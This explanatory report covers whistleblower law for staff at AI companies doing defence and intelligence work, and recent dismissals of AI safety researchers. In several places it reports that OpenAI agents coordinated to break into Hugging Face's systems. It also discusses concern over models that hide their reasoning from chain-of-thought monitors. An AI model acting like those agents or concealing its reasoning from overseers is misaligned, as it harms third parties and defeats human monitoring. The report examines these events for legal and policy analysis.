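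An employee of a Defense Department contractor can report to any member of Congress, a representative of a congressional committee, a law-enforcement agency, a court or the department's staff who oversee the contract. She can also go to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, or to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside a government agency. Inside her company, she can tell someone responsible for investigating misconduct. The statute that protects these reports doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

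If the company retaliates, the employee has three years to complain to an inspector general, who normally has 180 days to report. The head of the agency can then order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the agency refuses, or issues no order within 210 days, she can sue the company and ask for a jury. No employment agreement can waive these rights.

Section 4712 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* gives similar protection to people who work for contractors of civilian agencies, but it creates no new right to disclose classified information.

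Both laws exclude much intelligence work. They do not protect an employee of an intelligence agency's contractor if her report relates to an intelligence agency's activity, or if she discovered the problem while working for such an agency.

Suppose the engineer finds that a model's safety filter stops working in long conversations. Section 4701 may protect her report if she discovers this on an Army logistics project, but it doesn't apply if she discovers it while installing the same model at the NSA, even though the company also sells the model to the public and the fault is not secret.

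### Protection for intelligence work

She would instead have to rely on section 3234 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*. It covers staff and contractors of the NSA, the CIA, four other named agencies, and any other organisation that the President designates as primarily doing intelligence work.

This section protects reports of violations of federal law, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Unlike section 4701, it doesn't require the mismanagement to be gross. But its list of recipients is shorter. The engineer can tell her supervisors, the heads of her company and the agency, the appropriate inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence, or the House and Senate intelligence committees and their members. The section doesn't cover a report to any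 other member of Congress.

The section's main weakness is its enforcement, which Congress left to the President. Congress gave the employee no express right to sue, so she has to seek help from the branch of government she may be accusing.

A company can also remove her from a project if an authorized agency official gives it an order that leaves no discretion. If the agency withdraws her clearance, she may have no other work to do. A separate law forbids agencies to withdraw a clearance as a reprisal, but an agency can defend itself by showing that it would have withdrawn it anyway (Congressional Research Service, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections*, 2018).

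Some people may not be covered by any of these laws. Section 3234 excludes the FBI, and the contractor laws exclude all intelligence work, including the FBI's. An engineer who adapts a model for FBI counterintelligence may therefore be unable to use any of them against her company.

### How an "urgent concern" reaches Congress

Intelligence staff and contractors can also ask an inspector general to send a complaint to Congress. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", which includes a serious problem or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or a reprisal for reporting an urgent concern. A serious problem must be a matter of national security, not just a difference of opinion about public policy.

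If an agency tells Congress that analysts check every surveillance target an AI system proposes, and a contractor knows that they don't, her report of the false statement would qualify, but her opinion that the agency should not use AI for surveillance at all would not.

The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* sets out the procedure:

1. She submits the complaint in writing to an inspector general. Staff and contractors of the NSA can use the Defense Department's inspector general or the one for the whole intelligence community. If she can't submit it in writing, the inspector general must make a written record of what she says.
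2. She confirms that she intends to report the matter to Congress. The inspector general then has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. The inspector general sends the complaint and this decision to the head of the agency.
4. The head of the agency has seven days to forward them to the House and Senate intelligence committees, and may add comments. An agency head with a conflict of interest must return the complaint, and the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence instead. For agencies within the Defense Department, it also goes to the Defense Secretary.
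5. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, she can contact the committees herself. She must first tell the head of the agency, through the inspector general, what she plans to report. She must then obtain and follow the agency head's directions for contacting the committees securely.

The inspector general must tell the whistleblower about each step within three days. She can tell the committees' members and staff that she has filed a complaint, and when, so they know to ask for it. But she can't ask a court to review what the inspector general or the agency head did.

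The 1998 law that created this procedure did not protect people who used it from retaliation, as the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Classified Complaints* page warns. Section 3234 now protects people who use the procedure at the agencies it covers.

### Where to send a classified complaint

The Defense Department's hotline divides complaints by how secret their contents are:

| Contents | How to send them |
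|---|---|
| Unclassified | The public website |
| Secret | A website or email address on SIPRNet, the department's network for secret information; other methods only under its security manual |
| Top secret | A website or email address on JWICS, a separate network for top-secret information, or a courier arranged in advance; never by post |

Anyone unsure how to file can call the hotline's ordinary number to ask, without describing the classified facts, and can arrange to speak on a secure line. This matters for AI company staff, who may be able to reach SIPRNet or JWICS only from a customer's office, where they would be filing on a computer that belongs to the agency they are complaining about.

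People sometimes see classified information without having clearance for it, such as a document filed in the wrong folder. Under a change that Congress made in December 2024, they can disclose it to an intelligence agency's inspector general without breaking a secrecy agreement or the laws against unauthorised disclosure. They must still follow the security procedures for sending it, and the change doesn't excuse taking the document home.

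### Secrecy agreements and the missing notice

Before people receive classified information, the government makes them sign a secrecy agreement. The standard one is Standard Form 312, and a second form, 4414, covers especially sensitive intelligence. Unlike a company NDA, these agreements protect the government's secrets, and the company can't release anyone from them. The NSA describes its agreements as a lifetime obligation. People who sign them must submit for review anything they plan to publish, and must not confirm or deny information about the agency that has already appeared in public.

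Congress forbids agencies to spend money on enforcing a secrecy agreement unless the agreement contains a notice about whistleblowing. The notice states that the agreement does not override existing rights to communicate with Congress, to report violations of law and serious dangers to an inspector general, or to use other whistleblower protections. It works like the carve-out in a company NDA, but it doesn't allow anyone to give classified information to someone who isn't authorised to have it.

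The NSA often left the notice out. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) found the current wording in both standard forms but in none of the five secrecy agreements the NSA wrote itself. One of the five had some older language about whistleblowers, and the other four didn't mention them. The notice was also missing from five other documents that implied a duty of secrecy without being labelled as secrecy agreements, and from the template for the electronic forms that people accept before entering restricted programmes.

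The true number may be higher, because the NSA could not give the inspector general a list of its agreements. The inspector general's staff had warned the agency about possible problems before the formal review, but the agency had not made the necessary changes. It has now agreed to correct the problems.

The review covered only government employees' agreements. Congress lets agencies write different terms for contractors in intelligence work, so an engineer at an AI company should read the agreement she signed rather than assume it matches the standard form. If the notice is missing, the agency can't spend money to enforce the agreement, but prosecutors can still charge her if she leaks.

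### When SB 53 leaves out the government

*California SB 53* (2025) protects some reports of catastrophic risk, but it excludes any risk arising from "lawful activity of the federal government". Legislators added this exclusion by amendment, according to the California State Assembly.

Suppose the Army uses a company's model to attack an enemy's power grid without human oversight, and a risk evaluator at the company fears that hospitals will lose power and more than 50 people will die. An autonomous cyberattack on that scale would normally count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but if the Army is acting lawfully, the exclusion applies and SB 53 doesn't protect her report. Section 4701 might protect it because it has no such exclusion, though it's unclear whether "public health or safety" covers people in an enemy country.

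If the evaluator reasonably believes that the attack is illegal, she can argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, and section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code may also protect a report to a government agency. But many military uses of AI that alarm people are probably legal. In a 2026 letter to the Defense Secretary, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, US Senator Warren points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war.

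The exclusion doesn't cover everything connected with a military contract. If the company keeps the Army's version of the model, which has fewer safeguards, on a poorly protected server where criminals could steal it and use it for attacks, the danger comes from the company's conduct. A covered employee could report it under SB 53 without mentioning how the Army uses the model.

### What an engineer on a classified project can say

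The San Francisco engineer in the earlier example works for a company that told customers a model had passed a safety test when it had failed. In this version, the company has also volunteered the model for government testing. The engineer has the clearance to read the NSA's classified assessment, which shows that the model can break into a particular kind of government system.

She now knows two facts about the same danger, and the rules for them are different:

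| Recipient | The company's own failed test | The NSA's classified result |
|---|---|---|
| Her managers | Yes | Only those with the right clearance and a need to know |
| California's Attorney General | Yes, as evidence of false advertising | No |
| The Defense Department's inspector general | Yes | Yes, by a secure route |
| Members of Congress | Yes, if the company is a federal contractor and no intelligence exclusion applies | Only through the secure procedures for the intelligence committees |
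| Her own lawyer | Yes | Only if the government has authorised the lawyer to receive it |
| A journalist | No general protection | No, and it may be a crime |

She could therefore send the Attorney General the letter she had planned. She should not add that a government test found something worse, because even that hint might reveal classified information. Unclassified facts can also become classified when combined, so she should ask the inspector general's office about any detail that could confirm the NSA's result.

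Whistleblowers can usually leave out classified details by describing the consequences of a problem or pointing to unclassified documents, according to the Government Accountability Project's *Working with Whistleblowers as a Journalist*. This works well for the engineer because her company ran its own test, but it would not help a colleague who had seen only the NSA's result. He could go to the inspector general, but the independent tip platforms that refuse classified material would have to turn him away.

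People can mistake unclassified information for classified information, and vice versa. The government marks many documents "Controlled Unclassified Information". These are not classified, though the engineer's company NDA may still cover them. Classified information usually stays classified after a newspaper publishes it, so she can't safely confirm a leaked report.

An executive order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. A whistleblower who thinks they have done so can formally challenge the classification, but must keep the information secret while officials decide.

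Her protection from retaliation is less certain than her right to speak to the inspector general. Section 3234 covers employees of an intelligence agency's contractors, but a company that volunteers a model for testing may not have a contract with the NSA. Its staff could therefore take on the duty of secrecy without gaining that protection. SB 53 might protect her if she works on safety, because it covers reports to "a federal authority" about catastrophic risk, and an inspector general should count as one. But the model's ability to help human attackers may not count as a catastrophic risk, for the reason given earlier.

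Some employees object to military work without having any wrongdoing to report. Before the May agreements, more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter urging the company to reject classified work because they thought the broad contract terms left few enforceable limits on how the military could use its AI (Lau and Frame, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An employee can make that argument without revealing a secret. But section 4701 wouldn't protect her for signing such a letter, because it doesn't cover disclosures to the public and a disagreement about policy is not evidence of misconduct.

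### The European and British exclusions

Article 3 of the EU's whistleblower directive leaves national security to each member state. It excludes reports about breaches of defence or security procurement rules, unless other EU legislation covers them, and it doesn't affect the laws that protect classified information. The directive's protection for revealing trade secrets therefore doesn't excuse an engineer in Dublin who discloses a classified document without authorisation.

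Under Article 2, the AI Act also doesn't apply to AI systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company built them. If a company in Paris makes a targeting system only for the French army, an employee who thinks it is unsafe can't report this as a breach of the AI Act. France's whistleblower law is broader, but it too excludes national defence secrets.

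The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so many products with other uses are still covered. If the company sells the same system to police forces, the Act can apply to that use. A general-purpose model that is available to the public also remains covered even if an army uses it. An employee could therefore report that the public model lacks the safeguards the Act requires, as long as her evidence comes from the company's civilian work and isn't classified.

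In the UK, the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to government contractors and their staff as well as officials. An employee of an AI company that supplies the Ministry of Defence commits a crime if she makes a damaging disclosure of protected defence information without authority. Members of the intelligence services, and people the government has notified that they are under the same rule, commit a crime if they disclose intelligence information without authority, even if this causes no damage. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

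The Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, confirmed this in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former intelligence officer who had given documents to a newspaper. Britain's whistleblower law does not protect disclosures that are a crime to make, and it excludes people employed for the purposes of the intelligence services.

An engineer in London can still raise a concern through authorised channels. If a model gives soldiers dangerous advice, she can normally tell the ministry official who manages the contract, because contractors may disclose information as part of their work unless an official restriction forbids it. Sending the same details to a member of Parliament could be a crime, even though MPs are on the list of people who can receive ordinary whistleblowing reports.

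### Do the official channels work?

The main argument for these exclusions is that a leak can cause harm the leaker cannot foresee. An engineer who reveals that a model found a weakness in an enemy's network may not know that spies are using that weakness, or that someone's life depends on keeping it secret. An inspector general can investigate the same complaint without alerting the enemy. There is also a democratic argument for excluding policy disagreements, which is that policy should be set by a government voters can remove rather than by a contractor's engineer.

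These arguments depend on the official channels working. Russell Tice, a former NSA employee, tried in the mid-2000s to tell the congressional intelligence committees about agency conduct he believed was probably illegal. The chairman of the Senate committee did not respond. Staff of the House committee met him but concluded that neither they nor any member had the clearances to hear his complaint, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Would-Be NSA Whistleblower Can't Get Congress' Attention*. The NSA told him to go through an inspector general first and then follow the Defense Secretary's instructions.

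Congress has improved the procedure since then, partly because of a 2019 case. An intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from the committees after Justice Department lawyers advised him that it was not an urgent concern. The inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, and they received it about six weeks after the officer filed it.

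In 2022, Congress gave inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. An agency head therefore can't again withhold a complaint by disputing that it is an urgent concern. But someone in Tice's position would still need the agency's directions before going to the committees directly, and no court could review a refusal to provide those directions.

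Inspectors general are also vulnerable. In 2020, Trump dismissed the one who had handled the Ukraine complaint, and in January 2025 he dismissed more than a dozen others, including the Defense Department's.

These cases don't show how often the channels fail, because Tice and the Ukraine complaint became famous when something went wrong, while a complaint that an inspector general resolved would probably remain secret. The NSA's missing notices are better evidence of a routine problem, since the inspector general discovered they were missing by searching the agency's files. They show that the agency neglected to tell people about their rights, but not that it punished anyone for using them.

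Congress may also know too little about military AI to recognise a problem without help from insiders. Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had told legislators nothing about the eight agreements except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She is not on the intelligence committees, which may have received more details in secret. But if they haven't seen the contracts either, an engineer at one of the companies could be the only person willing to tell them that the military has broken a contract's terms.

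The need for secrecy justifies controlling who receives classified information, but it is a weaker reason to stop intelligence contractors' staff from suing over retaliation. Congress could let them sue without giving them any new right to disclose secrets, as it already does for the staff of civilian contractors. The government could rightly object that some of these lawsuits might expose secret programmes. But judges already have ways to handle classified evidence, and many cases wouldn't need any. For example, an engineer fired for reporting that her company had billed the NSA for tests it never ran could often prove her case with timesheets and invoices.

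## What has happened to AI company staff who spoke out?

Several people have lost their jobs at AI and technology companies after raising concerns, and most of the resulting disputes are about the company's real reason for dismissing them. Companies rarely admit that they fired someone for reporting a problem. They usually cite poor performance or a policy violation, and the employee has to show that the report played a part.

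### Proving retaliation

Suppose the engineer whose model failed its safety test writes to California's Attorney General. Six weeks later, her company fires her and says she downloaded files without permission. Section 1102.6 of the California Labor Code sets the burden of proof for claims under section 1102.5, and it works in two stages:

1. She must show that her letter was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. It doesn't have to be the main reason.
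2. If she succeeds, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway, for legitimate reasons unrelated to the letter.

An email from her manager complaining about the letter would help her at the first stage. At the second stage, the company's case would be stronger if it had fired other people for similar downloads, and weaker if her colleagues had done the same thing without punishment.

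In 2022, the California Supreme Court ruled that whistleblowers don't have to prove that the company's stated reason for firing them was false, as some courts had required. The case was brought by Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for the manufacturer PPG. He had reported that his supervisor told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong colours so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. PPG said it fired him for poor sales. Under the ruling, Lawson could win even if his sales were poor, unless PPG proved that it would have fired him for that reason alone.

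The US Supreme Court took a similar view of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2024, when it held that an analyst at the bank UBS did not have to prove his employer meant to retaliate. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would use the same two stages.

Under SB 497, a California law in effect since January 2024, courts presume retaliation if a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company produces evidence of another reason. The engineer lost her job after six weeks, so she could use this presumption even without an incriminating email. She would still have to show that the law protected her letter.

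The presumption is part of section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers reports under section 1102.5. SB 53's protections are in a separate chapter, so a court might not apply the presumption to a report of a danger that broke no law. The presumption may also help safety staff less than other employees. A researcher who raises concerns every week will always have raised one in the past 90 days, so her employer could argue that the timing is weak evidence of retaliation.

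### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were safety researchers at OpenAI. Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers read this text for signs that a model plans to misbehave. By summer 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the three researchers say they raised concerns inside OpenAI about such designs.

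In August, Balesni and some colleagues drafted a proposal that AI companies agree not to build models that hide their reasoning from humans. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research. Balesni says he had removed company secrets from that version and that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the subject.

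Korbak dealt with outsiders as part of his job. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR investigate and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

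The researchers say that OpenAI put nothing in writing. Their accounts of what it told them, and the company's replies, compare as follows:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the only reason |
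| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, and disappearing messages | He had permission and removed sensitive details | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. In their open letter, they also say they were not The Information's source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

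OpenAI defended the firings on 9 October. Its statement, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but did not explain the breach. According to KJZZ, the company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns.

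OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. An employer can have good reasons for this, because explaining a leak might reveal the secret and publicly accusing someone might lead to a defamation suit. But without those details, outsiders can't check whether the alleged breaches were serious.

### What the researchers asked for

The researchers posted their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside evaluators inside the company, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its safety staff talk openly with other researchers. They also asked for clear rules about how employees may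 work with outside safety groups.

A research leader at OpenAI replied that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, pointed out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and considered the rules on outside contacts a better test. Balesni and Korbak had feared that the firings would end OpenAI's work with METR, but by late October the company had announced a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from the inside. METR said, however, that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

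Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but employees who are afraid would be unlikely to say so publicly.

### Is an outside evaluator a protected recipient?

A conversation with METR probably isn't a protected disclosure in California, even if the subject is a crime. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect reports to government bodies and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI had given METR authority to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so telling METR was like telling an internal investigator. But both laws refer to another employee, and METR's staff worked for METR, not OpenAI.

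An employee who has the company's permission to talk to an evaluator does not breach her NDA by doing so, but the permission may cover only some subjects or ways of communicating. OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about what those limits were. In October, Anthropic announced a deal to give METR staff access similar to its own employees', and told its employees to share information with METR staff except in categories such as model architectures. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking the kind of information Anthropic excluded, so a clear rule like Anthropic's might have prevented the dispute, though it would not have made METR a protected recipient.

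European companies could solve this more easily, because the EU's whistleblower directive lets a company have an outside organisation run its internal reporting channel. If an AI company appointed an evaluator to do this, an engineer in Dublin who reported a breach of EU law to the evaluator would be using the company's own channel.

### Did the researchers make a protected report inside OpenAI?

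If the three sued, their lawyers would probably rely on what they had told people inside the company. Korbak says he spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He could make a protected disclosure to a manager with authority over him, and probably to a senior executive too.

The content of the warnings is a bigger obstacle to legal protection. A company does not break the law merely by building a model whose reasoning humans can't read. Section 1102.5 would apply only if the researchers reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaching a legal duty, such as a commitment in its published safety framework. SB 53 could protect a warning about a danger that breaks no law, and it most clearly covers safety researchers. But the danger must be specific, substantial and potentially catastrophic, and OpenAI could argue that a worry about future designs was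 too general.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues more broadly that SB 53 would not have protected many of the best-known AI insiders from being fired, either because it did not cover their jobs or because they noticed a problem before it had done any harm.

Anything the researchers told managers about the Hugging Face attack might be easier to protect, because the agents had already broken into another company's computers. Korbak and Balesni both worked on the investigation. If either reported that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to control its agents, section 1102.5 could cover that report.

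OpenAI could not defeat such a claim by showing that the report was part of Korbak's job, since section 1102.5 applies regardless of an employee's duties. SB 53 protects only people who work on risk, so it would achieve very little if it excluded the warnings they give at work. It also would not matter that OpenAI already knew about the attack. In 2023, the California Supreme Court held that a nightclub worker made a protected disclosure when she complained to the owner about her unpaid wages, even though he presumably knew he hadn't paid her.

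If a court found that the researchers had made a protected report, it would then consider why OpenAI fired them. If they had made a report under section 1102.5 in the 90 days before they were fired, they could use the presumption of retaliation. OpenAI would reply that its investigation started with a news story, not with anyone's safety concerns, and that it would have fired any employee who handled information in the same way. To prove this, it would need to show the court the evidence it has kept private.

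OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which would invite a comparison between the researchers and staff who had broken similar rules and kept their jobs. Because the messages disappeared, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether they contained secrets.

### Political and legal responses

On the day the news broke, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November.

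The letter mentioned another warning, which The New York Times had reported. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) writes that two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch had imagined an employee who foresaw the attack and told the government. The two OpenAI employees came close to foreseeing it, but they took their concerns to company executives.

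Casar and his colleagues could not force OpenAI to answer a letter. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. A committee could then demand the records of OpenAI's investigation, but it could not reinstate the researchers.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law. The case centres on the Hugging Face attack, which Bonta blamed on a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The litigation could reveal more internal warnings, but a ruling that OpenAI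 ran unsafe tests would not establish why it fired anyone.

No lawsuit by the three researchers had become public by early December. That is weak evidence about the strength of their case, because employees generally have three years to sue under section 1102.5. If their contracts require arbitration, they could also bring a claim without creating a public court record.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

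In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers over alleged leaks: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems more intelligent than humans, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. He had also sent some board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said the company told him that the memo was one reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

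Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive details from a document before sharing it, and both had also taken a concern to the board. But Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him which document led to his firing, while the researchers fired in 2026 say they still don't know what information they mishandled.

Aschenbrenner would have struggled to rely on section 1102.5 because weak security was not clearly illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers such lapses, so it would be more useful to someone in his position. It would protect an employee for sending a memo like his if the recipients had authority to fix the problem, but not for sending a document like his to outside researchers.

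### Attaullah Baig and Robert Gruendel

Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in a San Francisco federal court in September 2025. He says he discovered that about 1,500 engineers could copy users' personal data without leaving a record, and that the company did too little about the theft of more than 100,000 accounts a day. He warned his managers and later wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta fired him in February 2025.

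Baig relies on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so he has to connect these security problems to shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. He argues that Meta hid the risks from investors and violated a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Meta says that it dismissed him for poor performance, that several senior engineers had judged his work inadequate, and that he has distorted the facts.

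The Labor Department's safety agency had already rejected Baig's retaliation complaint, according to Meta. That decision does not bind the court, which considers a Sarbanes-Oxley claim afresh. Baig says criticism of his performance began only days after he first reported the problems. If he can prove this, the poor reviews would support his claim as well as Meta's defence. Meta could answer that a manager must be able to criticise weak work even when the employee has recently complained.

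Robert Gruendel led product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. In November 2025, he sued the company in federal court, alleging that it had fired him in September, days after his most detailed safety complaints. He says he told the chief executive that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that Figure presented a safety plan to investors and gutted it after they invested. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations false.

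Existing law covers Gruendel's claims better than it covers a warning about an opaque AI model. California protects workers who report hazards in their workplace, and misleading investors can be fraud. It would also help him that he was dismissed soon after he complained. Figure's best defence would be documents criticising his work that date from before his complaints.

A former xAI engineer has brought a similar case, according to Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. The law firm notes that damages in a wrongful termination suit can include equity the employee lost by being fired early.

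### Resigning in public

Some employees resign and explain why without waiting for the company to respond. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in September 2026, shortly after reading METR's report on how hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face. In a message that spread widely online, he warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity.

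Lawmakers took notice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then endorsed "pacing", the idea of slowing the most advanced AI research so that safety work can keep up. It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused, because more than a thousand AI company employees had signed a letter in July calling for pacing, and the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the public.

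A resignation does not normally end a confidentiality agreement, as Daniel Kokotajlo found when he left OpenAI. Coxon could give his opinion and discuss METR's report, because METR had published it. An employee in his position who knew of an unpublished test result could not safely reveal it, even after resigning. To use it, he would have to take it to a lawyer or an authority the law allows him to tell.

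Resigning also makes it harder to sue for retaliation. California courts treat a resignation as a dismissal only if the employer made working conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have left. Someone who quits over the direction of the industry will rarely meet that test. An employee who leaves can also lose unvested equity or a sponsored visa.

Employees can sometimes criticise the industry without leaving first. While he worked at OpenAI, Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI says it did not fire them for speaking out, but colleagues who read those posts may now be less willing to write their own.

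### How often do whistleblowers suffer?

Beri and Baker tried to measure how often speaking up ends badly across industries, which famous disputes can't show. Their March 2026 study covered 30 past whistleblowers, drawn at random from lists by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. They typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours researching each case. All the cases predate the current disputes at AI companies.

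Beri and Baker found that 57% to 67% of the 30 people in their sample faced retaliation, and that whistleblowing harmed the career prospects of 43% to 57%. These figures are ranges because some information was missing. For example, at least 17 people faced retaliation, but the true number could be as high as 20. Four people received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies.

The sample is too small to give a precise rate. Even if the lists were representative, the real proportion facing retaliation could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The lists also include only people whose disclosures succeeded and became well known. Retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, which probably pushes the figure up. But people whose employers fired them before anyone took their reports seriously are unlikely to appear, which would push it down.

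The sample differs from AI company staff in other ways. About 43% of the cases involved government bodies. The average whistleblower was 45, while Korbak, Balesni and Wang were 32, 27 and 28. AI researchers with rare skills may find new work more easily than most whistleblowers. But there are only a few leading AI companies, and an employee who has upset one may worry about her reputation with the others.

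Surveys of AI insiders have a different weakness, because people who answer a whistleblowing group's questions, as in AIWI's anonymous survey, may be more worried than their colleagues. The July letter on pacing gives a rough idea of how many will criticise the industry openly. Wang counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of employees at the leading labs. Far fewer might be willing to report an employer alone, which is much riskier than signing a letter alongside a thousand colleagues.
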